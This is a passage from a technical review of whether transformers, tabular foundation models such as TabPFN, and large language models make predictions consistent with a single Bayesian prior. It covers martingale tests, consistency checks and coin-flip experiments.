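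The simplest martingale posterior comes from predicting with the raw frequency. After 5 heads in 32 flips, this rule gives heads a probability of 5/32, and updating it on its own simulated flips produces long-run frequencies that follow a Beta(5, 27) distribution. No proper prior over biases produces this rule, even though the result looks like an ordinary posterior, because the rule makes no prediction before the first flip and predicts heads forever after a single head. Fong and colleagues see the freedom to work without a prior as an advantage, because a statistician can choose a good predictive rule directly. But it also means that a sensible-looking posterior from one prompt is weak evidence that a network has a prior.

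Recovering both a prior and several posteriors gives a stronger test, because Bayes' rule has to connect them.

### Results on coins, urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues first tested a two-layer transformer trained on coins with biases drawn from the uniform distribution. With an empty prompt, the 1,000 estimates closely followed the uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, they followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). The researchers also compared estimates with the exact posteriors for eight other prompts, from coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9.

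For the other problems, the networks were trained on small, fixed sets of tasks, for which the memorizing and generalizing predictors have very different posteriors. Familiar prompts came from a training task and unfamiliar ones from a new task.

| Problem | Training tasks | Recovered prior | Posterior, familiar prompt | Posterior, unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns with 12 outcomes | 8 | Training urns | Memorizing | Similar to familiar prompt |
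| Regression with 8 coefficients | 8 | Training vectors | Memorizing | Neither memorizing nor generalizing |
| Markov chains with 10 states | 4 | Training matrices | Memorizing, but a looser match | Similar to familiar prompt |

With eight training vectors, the regression network's prior was therefore concentrated near those eight vectors rather than spread over the normal distribution they came from. The method requires a distribution to sample from, so Aswadi and colleagues replaced the network's usual single-number output with probabilities over intervals, as in a PFN.

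They suggest two reasons for the looser match on Markov chains. A transition matrix for ten states has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for an urn, but the two networks have roughly the same number of weights. The method's error probably contributes too. Continuations of 400 steps visit each state only about 40 times, so the counts added to avoid zeros lower the average estimate of a transition probability of 0.3 to about 0.26.

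For urns, Aswadi and colleagues saw the shift from memorizing to generalizing with more training tasks in the recovered posteriors, but not when they compared predictions over the 16 draws of the prompt. They note that the network is closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. The continuations run to 255 draws, so the recovered posterior also depends on the network's much later predictions. This makes the method more sensitive, but if a network's early predictions fit one prior and its later predictions another, the procedure blends them into one distribution that describes neither.

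### The regression posterior that matches neither reference

The exception in the table is the regression network trained on eight vectors and prompted with eight examples from a new vector. Aswadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. The network may really depart from both reference posteriors on unfamiliar prompts, or its joint distribution may violate the conditions that the method needs, in which case the estimates are not draws from a posterior.

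A single implicit prior could still produce the mismatch if it had a small component that the recovery missed. A reasoner whose prior covered only the eight training vectors, as the recovered prior appears to, would have the memorizing posterior after any prompt. But 3,000 continuations from an empty prompt are too few to reveal a component with a weight of, say, one in a million. An unfamiliar prompt can make such a component dominant, because a few outputs that a training vector predicts badly cut that vector's likelihood by a factor of millions. The component would have to differ from the generalizing prior. The result does show that a prior recovered from an empty prompt may be a poor guide to how the network will respond to unfamiliar data.

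To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to check the conditions on the network itself. Aswadi and colleagues did not do this, and they know of no practical test for it. They argue that matching a known reference is enough to validate a recovered distribution. This is reasonable, but it means that, for now, the method's results are most secure where researchers could already calculate the answer. It is unknown whether the method works on large language models.

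## Predictions that no prior could produce

A network can differ from a Bayesian reference predictor by using a different prior or by making predictions that contradict one another, so that no prior fits them all. After 50 heads in 320 flips, a reasoner with the two-point prior still gives heads a probability of 0.2, which is a poor prediction but consistent with all its others. Comparing a predictor's own predictions can show that it has no prior, without the data about the coin that would be needed to show that a prior is wrong.

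### The conditions that one prior imposes

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, set out two conditions that hold together exactly when a predictor's joint distribution is exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that meets them over unlimited sequences has exactly one prior. Both must hold after every possible history:

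1. The next prediction does not depend on the order of the past observations.
2. For any outcomes A and B, the probability of A next and then B equals the probability of B next and then A.

If A covers every possible outcome, the second condition becomes the martingale property described earlier: the current prediction must equal the weighted average of the possible next ones. For a coin, let p be the current probability of heads, and let p_H and p_T be the probabilities after one more head or tail. The property then requires

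p × p_H + (1 − p) × p_T = p

The left side is the probability of heads two flips ahead, averaged over both outcomes of the flip in between. Some networks can also predict a later observation directly, without being given the ones in between. That marginal prediction must equal the same kind of average over conditional predictions. This follows from the law of total probability, so it holds for every joint distribution, exchangeable or not.

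For coin flips, order invariance and the martingale property together guarantee that some prior produces the predictions. Subtracting p × p_H from both sides of the martingale equation leaves (1 − p) × p_T = p × (1 − p_H), which is the second condition for heads and tails. With three or more outcomes, the martingale property constrains only sums over pairs of outcomes, so individual pairs can still violate the second condition.

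Neither property is enough alone. The earlier rule that gives 0.8 to whichever side is in the lead ignores order but lacks the martingale property, since after one head its average next prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, not 0.8. Another rule starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward each outcome, to 1 after heads and to 0 after tails. It has the martingale property at every step but depends on order, predicting 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads. But for stationary sequences, whose probabilities do not depend on where one starts observing, the martingale property alone is equivalent to exchangeability (Fortini and Petrone, *Quasi-Bayes properties of a recursive procedure for mixtures*, 2019).

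### Two experts with fixed weights

The earlier fixed average of two coin predictors matched no prior, but the mismatch was tiny. It is much larger if a predictor always gives equal weight to two experts, one certain that the coin's bias is 0.9 and one with a uniform prior. For heads, heads, tails, the uniform expert predicts heads with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. The averaged predictions are 0.7, 0.783 and 0.825, so the sequence has probability 0.7 × 0.783 × 0.175 = 0.096. The other orders come out differently:

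| Sequence | Fixed equal weights | Weights that update on the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.106 | 0.082 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The last column uses a mixture prior, so all three orders have the same probability. A first flip of tails is five times as probable under the uniform expert as under the certain one. Under the mixture prior, that flip lowers the certain expert's weight from 1/2 to 1/6, while the fixed average keeps it at 1/2.

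The fixed average also lacks the martingale property. It predicts heads with probability 0.7 before any flips, but its average prediction after one self-generated flip is 0.7 × 0.783 + 0.3 × 0.617 = 0.733. The average rises because the combined predictor generates heads more often than the uniform expert predicts, and the uniform expert updates on the extra heads as if they were evidence about the coin. It reaches 0.814 after 10 self-generated flips, 0.870 after 100 and 0.890 after 1,000, without any real flips. With long enough continuations, the predictive Monte Carlo procedure that Aswadi and colleagues used would return estimates close to 0.9, which would look like a confident prior.

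### Where contradictions come from

Limited capacity is one cause, as with the earlier predictor that uses only the last flip. A network that cannot track how well each expert has predicted may likewise output something like a fixed average of their predictions.

Incomplete training is another source of predictions that no prior could produce. Log loss scores each prediction separately. Exact predictions would all be consistent with one another, but the loss has no term that rewards consistency between predictions that are slightly wrong.

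Position encodings can make a network's predictions depend on the order of its examples even when order carries no information. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, give this as one reason for using TabPFN rather than a language model as a predictor for statistical inference. TabPFN ignores the order of a table's rows by design, but not the order of its columns. It therefore averages its predictions over several random column orders, by default four for classification and eight for regression in the version they used. This makes the predictions more stable, but a fixed-weight average generally matches no prior.

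Chained queries reveal contradictions that cannot be seen in single queries. A tabular model predicts one column at a time, so to get a joint distribution for two columns, a user predicts the first, adds the result to the table as a known feature, and then predicts the second. Each prediction comes from a separate forward pass, and the network's design does not guarantee that the predictions are consistent with each other.

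### Consistency checks on tabular models

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two checks. Its wine data contain 6,497 bottles, each with eleven chemical measurements, a quality rating and a colour. One way to predict a bottle's quality is to delete the colour column and query the model. Another is to predict the colour, predict the quality once for red and once for white, and average the two results, weighting each by the predicted probability of its colour. The first check, marginalization consistency, requires the two answers to be equal. For the paper's example bottle, TabPFN-3 gives two very different distributions.

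The second check, factorization consistency, compares joint distributions. Predicting colour and then quality should give each combination the same probability as predicting quality and then colour. A model that passes this check also passes the first, but a model can pass the first and fail this one. Suppose a model predicts each of two yes/no columns, A and B, at 50%. Given B, it predicts that A matches B with probability 3/4, but given A, it still predicts B at 50%. It passes the first check for both columns, yet the probability of two yeses is 3/8 if it predicts B first and 1/4 if it predicts A first.

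Klötergens and colleagues measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They tested six classifiers on ten datasets and four regression models on seven. Every model failed both checks on every dataset. The table gives the range of average distances across the ten classification datasets for the most consistent classifier, the least consistent one and TabPFN-3:

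| Classifier | Marginalization | Factorization |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 0.001 to 0.031 | 0.004 to 0.059 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.006 to 0.051 | 0.017 to 0.063 |
| TabICL, first version | 0.008 to 0.062 | 0.025 to 0.094 |

On the wine data, TabPFN-3's distance on the first check averages 0.021 but reaches 0.66 for the worst bottle. Regression models did worse, with averages of at least 0.016 on the first check and 0.13 on the second. On Boston house prices, the second version of TabICL reached 0.48 on the second check.

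The classification figures contain no sampling error, because Klötergens and colleagues summed over every combination of classes. For regression they had to divide the outcomes into cells, which could itself create apparent violations, so they ran the same procedure on a Gaussian process that satisfies both conditions. Its apparent violations were at least 35 times smaller than the smallest average violation for any tabular model.

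More accurate models were not clearly more consistent. Training a model to predict each column from the others, as with TabDPT, did not help much either. TabDPT was relatively consistent on the first check but among the less consistent models on the second.

Klötergens and colleagues also prove that a violation implies prediction error. Let p* be the distribution that generated the data, and let Δ be the distance between the two joint predictions, p₁ and p₂. Then, with KL divergence in natural-log units,

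Δ² ≤ KL(p* ‖ p₁) + KL(p* ‖ p₂)

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that two predictions far apart cannot both be close to p*. A user can therefore detect error without knowing any true answers, but the guaranteed error is often tiny. For TabPFN-3 on the wine data, the average Δ of 0.021 guarantees an average extra log loss of only about 0.0003 bits per bottle. Even the Δ of 0.48 on house prices guarantees only about 0.16 bits. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that ignores its data and always gives the same joint distribution is perfectly consistent.

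### Whether an exact Bayesian would pass

The distribution p* passes both checks because it involves no learning. A Bayesian reasoner learns from a finite table, and the checks change the data it can learn from. Deleting the colour column removes the colours of all the bottles in the training rows as well as the colour of the new bottle, so the two predictions in the first check use different data.

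A small example shows that an exact Bayesian reasoner can fail. Each row of a table records one flip of coin A and one of coin B. The reasoner knows that the coins have the same bias and has a uniform prior over it. The only training row has heads for both coins.

- With column B deleted, the reasoner has seen one head and gives heads on A a probability of 2/3.
- With both columns, the reasoner predicts heads on A with probability 4/5 if the new B is heads and 3/5 if it is tails. With column A deleted, the reasoner gives heads on B a probability of 2/3. The average is 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.733.

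The gap of 0.067 is larger than any of the marginalization averages in the table, even though this reasoner has one prior and makes no mistakes. Keeping both training flips throughout would remove the gap, because the direct prediction and the average would then both be 3/4. Adding rows shrinks the gap slowly. With 1,000 rows and a bias near one half, it would typically still be about 0.01, which is within the range Klötergens and colleagues found for real classifiers.

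They accept in their appendix that their conditions are stricter than the ordinary law of total probability. That law applies to a fixed set of training data, and it matches their check only if deleting the training values of the unobserved column leaves the other column's prediction unchanged. They defend the stricter conditions by arguing that current tabular models cannot answer the queries the ordinary law needs. These models cannot take a column that is present in the training rows but absent from the new row. Marking the value as missing does not solve the problem, because a model may fill in a single value or treat the gap as information.

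The Gaussian process used as a control satisfies the extra requirement because, under its particular covariance, the training values of one column add nothing to the information in the other column. The control therefore measures the error from dividing outcomes into cells, but not the gap that an ordinary Bayesian would have.

The results show that tabular models' predictions do not match the distribution that generated the data, and that users get different answers depending on the order of their queries or on whether they fill in a missing value or drop its column. This does not establish that the models lack a prior. The largest gaps, such as 0.66 for one bottle after thousands of training rows, seem too big to come from the deleted column alone, but nobody has calculated the exact predictions under TabPFN's prior. Running the same checks on a small PFN and on its exact Bayesian counterpart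 would provide a baseline.

### Tests of the martingale property

Martingale tests avoid this problem because they keep the same columns and only add rows that the model generates. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports an early test on PFNs. The average spread of their predictions narrowed slightly over the first few self-generated rows, which violates the martingale property, and then stabilized.

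In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) take only the network's first prediction and then generate data with a separate statistical rule that has the martingale property by construction. They avoid relying on the network's updates partly because of evidence that other transformers, including the language models Falck and colleagues tested, violate this property.

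Ng and colleagues kept TabPFN for every step and asked whether it satisfies a weaker condition from Battiston and Cappello's *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025). Under this condition, predictions may drift on average, as long as the absolute drifts have a finite sum over an infinite sequence. The predictions still converge, and observations far along the sequence become approximately exchangeable.

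They started from 100 rows with two features and a yes/no outcome, held the features of all new rows at one value, and added up the absolute drift at each step until the table had about 1,100 rows. They repeated this for ten feature values. The totals kept growing, which suggests a violation. However, by the end the drift at each step was smaller than the network's numerical precision. Absolute errors cannot cancel, so an average rounding error of 0.0001 per step would add 0.1 to the total over 1,000 steps, even for an exact predictor. Holding the features fixed may also matter, because if feature values carry information about the task, a long run of identical ones could shift an exact Bayesian's predictions too.

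Because this test was inconclusive, Ng and colleagues relied on two practical checks. In the first, regression coefficients estimated from the growing table stabilized within 500 generated rows in most of 30 setups. In the second, regions meant to contain the true coefficients 95% of the time did so 90% to 100% of the time for linear regression on real data, but only 78% to 91% of the time for logistic regression on synthetic data. They conclude that TabPFN can give useful uncertainty estimates without the martingale property.

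That may well be right, but it does not settle whether a learner predicts from a single prior. The fixed-weight coin predictor has no prior, yet it passes both the stability check and the condition on total drift. Its frequencies of heads settle near 0.9, and its drift shrinks fast enough to have a finite sum.

Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) needed a similar condition in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN* for a formula that estimates TabPFN's uncertainty about the underlying task. They tested the condition on TabPFN, but the results were inconclusive because noise from the simulated continuations overwhelmed the signal. In a later version of the paper, they replaced the condition with weaker ones that let upward and downward drifts cancel, and tested these on transformers trained on coin flips with the uniform prior. For a coin, the average next prediction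 is a sum of two terms, so they could calculate the drift without simulation.

Fortini and colleagues compared a network trained for 600 steps with one trained for 50,000. The results for both were consistent with the weaker conditions, though the 600-step network had a visible bias in its drift. Neither network met the stronger condition that the researchers' original formula needed. All these conditions concern how fast drift fades over a long sequence, so a network that meets them may still make contradictory predictions on short ones. They did not test the weaker conditions on TabPFN, where the same noise would interfere.

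### Measuring the distance to the nearest prior

A trained network will almost never satisfy the conditions exactly, so the relevant quantity is the distance between its predictions and those of the closest predictor that has a prior. Consistency tests give a lower limit on this distance. The triangle argument of Klötergens and colleagues works for any reference distribution that satisfies the condition under test. If a single prior would force two predictions to be equal and they differ by Δ, any predictor that has a single prior must differ from at least one of them by Δ/2 or more. Fitting a flexible prior to the network's predictions gives an upper limit, provided the fit holds on sequences not used to choose it.

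For short sequences of coin flips, it is easy to calculate the exchangeable distribution closest to a predictor in KL divergence. It gives each sequence the average of the probabilities that the predictor assigns to all sequences with the same number of heads. For the fixed-weight predictor and three flips, this distribution comes from a real prior and is only 0.007 bits away. The obvious reference, the mixture of the two experts' priors, is 0.076 bits away. A poor match with one natural reference can therefore greatly overstate how far a predictor is from having a prior.

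The distance also depends on the data. The 0.007 bits are an average over sequences the predictor generates itself. On a long series of fair coin flips, the fixed-weight predictor would settle at 0.7 and lose about 0.126 bits per flip compared with the correct prediction. More generally, it settles halfway between 0.9 and the coin's true bias, and no prior does this for every coin. Anyone who claims that a network approximately has one prior should therefore specify for which sequences.

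The claim that a network predicts from a particular prior is informative if the network is much closer to that prior than the priors being compared are to each other. Feder and Urbanke's coin networks meet this standard on coins from their training priors, where each network's gap from its exact predictor was less than a thousandth of the difference between the two priors. Their two-layer networks for the hidden encoding do not, because after 1,024 tokens a simpler prior that ignores the hidden structure was closer to the exact predictor than the networks were.

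## Whether large language models update as one Bayesian predictor would

Feder and Urbanke calculated an exact Bayesian predictor for their small networks. Researchers cannot do this for a pretrained language model, because nobody chooses its prior and its training text comes from many sources. They can still give the model simple exchangeable data, such as coin flips, and compare its predictions with one another or with those from a standard prior.

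The dispute over the results involves three easily confused properties. Exact coherence means some prior reproduces all of the model's predictions. Low excess loss means the model's log loss is nearly as low as a Bayesian reference predictor's. A stable prior across prompts means the same prior describes the model's predictions however a user words or formats the question. A model could have any one of these properties without the others, except that exact coherence over all text would constrain the other two.

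### Drift in generated data

Falck and colleagues imagine a company testing a headache drug against ibuprofen on 100 patients. With results for 50 patients, the company must decide whether to continue. It uses a language model to generate results for the other 50 based on the first 50, repeats this many times, and averages how well the drug does across the completed trials.

Under the martingale property, the generated patients would not shift the model's predictions on average. If the predictions do shift, the company's decision depends partly on how many patients the model generates and in what order.

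To see whether this happens, Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data:

- flips of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- short patient records in words, in which half the patients have a symptom, and the probability of a disease is 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue the data many times, then checked whether the average changed between early and late generated observations and whether later changes correlated with earlier observations. For a Bayesian predictor, both quantities are zero apart from sampling noise. To allow for this noise, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference model and calculated the range that contained 95% of its results.

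| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly inside the range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normal data, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The choice of reference prior hardly affected the coin results. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 11), which strongly favours one side, moved the limits of the range by about 0.0001.

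Falck and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian mostly on short continuations, because they thought long ones would make it too easy to refute. A model with a 1% chance at each step of departing from the pattern, for example by switching to another kind of text, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Even so, they concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis.

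The results are strong evidence that these models, which date from 2023 or earlier, are not exactly coherent. They are less informative about how far the models are from having a prior, because a test of this kind can detect a very small drift with enough continuations, and Falck and colleagues did not convert the drifts into log loss.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they observed more flips. Like Aswadi and colleagues, they estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian reasoner, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closest to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coins because of their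 further training to follow instructions.

Drift can fade as a model generates more data. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a language model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its answer probabilities drift at first, which violates the martingale property, but later settle. Settling is not evidence of a prior, as the earlier example of the coin predictor with fixed weights showed. The paper also reports that extra training with a penalty for inconsistency greatly reduces the early drift without lowering accuracy, so at least some of the incoherence comes from the models' training.

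### Skewed priors and recent flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, and rescaled the two to sum to one.

Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads when tested on 50 wordings of the prompt, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The next prompts also stated the coin's bias, for instance that it lands on heads 20% of the time. A Bayesian reasoner who trusted that statement would give heads a probability of 0.2. Models without instruction training mostly ignored it and continued to give heads a probability of about 0.6 to 0.8. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

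Example flips affected the predictions much more than the stated bias did. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but a gap remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start from poor priors but update them in a broadly Bayesian way.

Their own measurements make the second half of this conclusion doubtful. To study updating within a single sequence, they used a coin whose bias dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Gupta and colleagues modified the usual updating of a Beta prior by first multiplying both counts by a discount factor γ, so that older flips gradually lost weight:

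heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the flip lands heads

tails count = γ × old tails count + 1 if the flip lands tails

The prediction is the heads count divided by the sum of the two. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values were all lower:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
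| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | – |

Over a long sequence, the discounted counts add up to only 1/(1 − γ) flips, though Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. The total is about 11 flips for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

Even at 0.88, the order of the flips greatly affects the prediction. Suppose a predictor starts from the uniform prior, discounts at the rate fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, and observes 5 heads in 32 flips. It predicts heads with probability 0.02 if the heads came first and 0.48 if they came last. With the same prior and no discount, it would predict 0.176 in both cases.

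The fit rules out a prior over fixed biases as a description of these predictions, because no such prior gives less weight to older flips. It does not rule out a prior that allows the bias to change, as it did in these data, because a Bayesian with that prior would also give older flips less weight. Even so, a memory of one or two flips would be hard to justify for a coin that changed once in 100 flips.

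The martingale tests could have missed this behaviour, because the discounted predictor has the martingale property for every value of γ, as does the earlier rule that moves a tenth of the way toward each outcome. A language model could therefore pass the drift tests on short continuations even if its predictions depend heavily on the order of the outcomes.

If a predictor discounts older flips, the spread of its estimates stops shrinking once the sequence is longer than its effective memory. Falck and colleagues found that the spread shrank slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which is consistent with discounting, although nobody has fitted a discount factor to those models.

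### The price of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail tests of exact coherence but argue that these failures matter for prediction only to the extent that they raise log loss.

Their first result extends the earlier identity for a single prediction to a whole sequence. Let bₜ be the Bayesian reference's prediction at step t and qₜ the model's. If the data come from the reference's own prior, then

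expected extra log loss over n observations = sum over t of the average KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)

They call the left side the excess code length because total log loss in bits is the length of the shortest message that can encode the data using the model's predictions. The identity has no separate term for violations of exchangeability. If a model would have predicted differently had the same flips come in another order, that affects its excess code length only through its predictions on the order that occurs.

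If the data come from another source, the model can also do better than the reference, as one of Feder and Urbanke's coin networks did.

The second result separates the cost of order from other errors. Suppose the order of the examples is arbitrary, so the Bayesian prediction b is the same for every ordering g. Let q_g be the model's prediction for ordering g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orderings. Then

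average KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J, the order-averaging gain, is how much a user would reduce log loss by averaging the model's predictions over orderings instead of using one ordering at random. It is never negative, and it is zero only when order doesn't affect the predictions.

Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.2, and the model predicts 0.15 for half the orderings and 0.25 for the other half. The averaged prediction is exactly right, so the first term on the right is zero and the whole loss of 0.012 bits comes from J. A difference of ten percentage points between orderings clearly violates exchangeability, but it adds little to the log loss.

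Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of the digits 0 and 1, and on sequences with four possible digits. Their reference for the two-digit case was the Beta(½, ½) prior, which predicts a 1 with probability (h + ½)/(n + 1) after h ones in n digits. The table gives the extra loss, in bits, on the one prediction that follows 256 observations:

| Model | Two digits, one ordering | Two digits, orderings averaged | Four digits, one ordering | Four digits, orderings averaged |
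|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed each model's prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution. In the two-digit case, this keeps the probability of each digit at or above 0.005, so a single very confident mistake cannot produce a very large loss. As they acknowledge, the figures therefore describe a slightly corrected version of each model. The correction can add at most 0.0145 bits to the loss, but it may remove much more where a model was overconfident.

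Averaging over orderings removed most of the extra loss, which suggests that order dependence was its main source at this length. The comparison is rough because the averaged figures use KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Averaging also does not give the model a prior, because a predictor can ignore the order of past observations and still lack one.

The 0.020 bits are large compared with the roughly 0.003 bits that an exact Bayesian predictor loses on flip 257 because it does not know the bias precisely. With both losses combined, Qwen2.5-7B predicts about as well after 256 flips as the Bayesian predictor does after 30. The 14B model does about as well as the Bayesian predictor does after 50. Feder and Urbanke's much smaller coin networks had a lower total gap over 256 predictions than either model had on flip 257 alone, but they had trained only on coin flips.

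Low excess loss could also come from a predictor that uses no prior, such as one that reports the raw frequency. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models' order-averaged predictions with both a Bayesian reference and the raw frequency. After four digits, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian reference by 0.134 bits, but after 256 the two references were too similar to distinguish. The models' predictions were about as close to those from a uniform prior (the rule of succession) as to those from a Beta(½, ½) prior. On short sequences, the models therefore resemble a Bayesian with some mild Beta prior, but the results do not establish which one.

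Chlon and colleagues traced the order dependence to the position encodings. They trained small transformers on coin flips, some without encodings and some with one of four common kinds. Order made a small difference in the models with encodings and none beyond rounding error in those without. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 but raised log loss by about 3%. A model can therefore become more coherent, in the sense of depending less on order, and still predict worse.

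The loss from sensitivity to order also varies by task. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over orderings of the passages saved 0.15 bits per token, compared with 0.014 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging saved Qwen2.5-7B only about 0.003 bits per question.

### Coin flips in a conversation

Most people use language models in conversations, where evidence arrives a little at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models under these conditions. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

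In Samanta and colleagues' coin experiment, the model received 100 flips, one per turn, from a coin with bias 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. At regular points, they had it predict the next flip by choosing between lettered options. They used the probability of each option's letter rather than asking the model for a number. Because models often favour an option for its position, they repeated each question with the options rotated and combined the results. They used the uniform prior as the reference.

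The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the reference probability was still moderate.

Such errors can increase log loss far more than those Chlon and colleagues measured. For a coin with bias 0.75, a hypothetical overconfident prediction of 0.95 adds an expected 0.32 bits of loss per flip compared with predicting 0.75, and an overly cautious prediction of 0.6 adds 0.07 bits.

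An overconfident model may still have a prior. A reasoner whose prior allowed only the biases 0.05 and 0.95 would be coherent and still predict heads with probability 0.95 after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips. The coin results are therefore evidence against both low excess loss and the uniform prior, but only weak evidence about exact coherence.

The format of the question may contribute to the overconfidence. If someone has to name one side of a coin that lands heads three times in four, "heads" is always the better answer. A model that learned during instruction tuning to choose the best option could give heads a probability close to 1, even if it would generate heads about 75% of the time when continuing a list of flips. Testing models without instruction tuning would help to separate the two effects, but Samanta and colleagues did not do this.

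A second experiment comes closer to testing coherence. Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer, each with typical ratings for a list of anonymously labelled films. The model then saw 50 ratings from one viewer, identified the viewer's probable type and predicted their rating of another film. As in the marginalization check on tabular models, the direct prediction should equal the average of the predictions for each type, weighted by the type's probability. Here the direct prediction and the average use the same evidence, so an exact Bayesian would pass the check.

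Larger models identified the type more reliably, but their rating predictions did not improve correspondingly. In some cases, predictions improved when Samanta and colleagues had the model assume the type to which it assigned the highest probability, and averaging over all the types gave similar results. The model's direct predictions therefore seem to have differed from the average implied by its own probabilities. Some of the remaining gap between the model and the Bayesian reference is unavoidable, because the model received only the average ratings for each type while the reference used their full distribution.

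### Consistency with a model's own probabilities

Most real questions have no agreed prior to compare a model against, so Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, test a model against its own probabilities. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the model supplies a prior over four fixed hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each. Chen and colleagues then measure the KL divergence between the model's actual posterior and the one that Bayes' rule gives for these numbers, which they call the information processing gap.

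Suppose a model assigns four diagnoses prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability of a positive test under each is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, according to the model. After a positive test, Bayes' rule requires posterior probabilities of 0.24, 0.44, 0.29 and 0.03. The gap between the model's posterior and the one Bayes' rule requires is zero if the model gives these numbers, whether or not its prior was sensible.

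Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned heuristic. Whether a model updates by Bayes' rule can therefore depend on the procedure. This is evidence against exact coherence, because a reasoner with one prior and one set of likelihoods would reach the same posterior with every procedure.

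Models often performed better on tasks with the heuristic updates than with exact Bayesian updates. Bayes' rule makes the best use of evidence only when the prior and likelihoods are right. If a model exaggerates how strongly each piece of evidence favours a hypothesis, exact updating multiplies the exaggerations, and a more cautious rule can do better. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. The result also means that the prior and likelihoods a model supplies leave out some of the information it uses when it judges the hypotheses directly.

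Consistency of this kind may increase with model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between its measure of consistency and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But Gupta and colleagues found that larger models in one family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had no better priors for coins and used example flips slightly less well. The overconfidence of larger models in *BayesBench* is compatible with the correlation, because a model can update in line with its own probabilities and still make predictions far from those of a uniform prior.

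### Whether the same prior holds in every prompt

Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on lists of digits, and Samanta and colleagues tested both models in conversations for *BayesBench*. In long lists of digits, the models' predictions were close to those from a mild Beta prior. In the conversations, predictions were above or below the reference across model sizes. When Samanta and colleagues gave models the same flips in a single prompt instead of one per turn, the smaller models' predictions changed visibly. A single prior over coin biases is unlikely to describe one of these models in every format.

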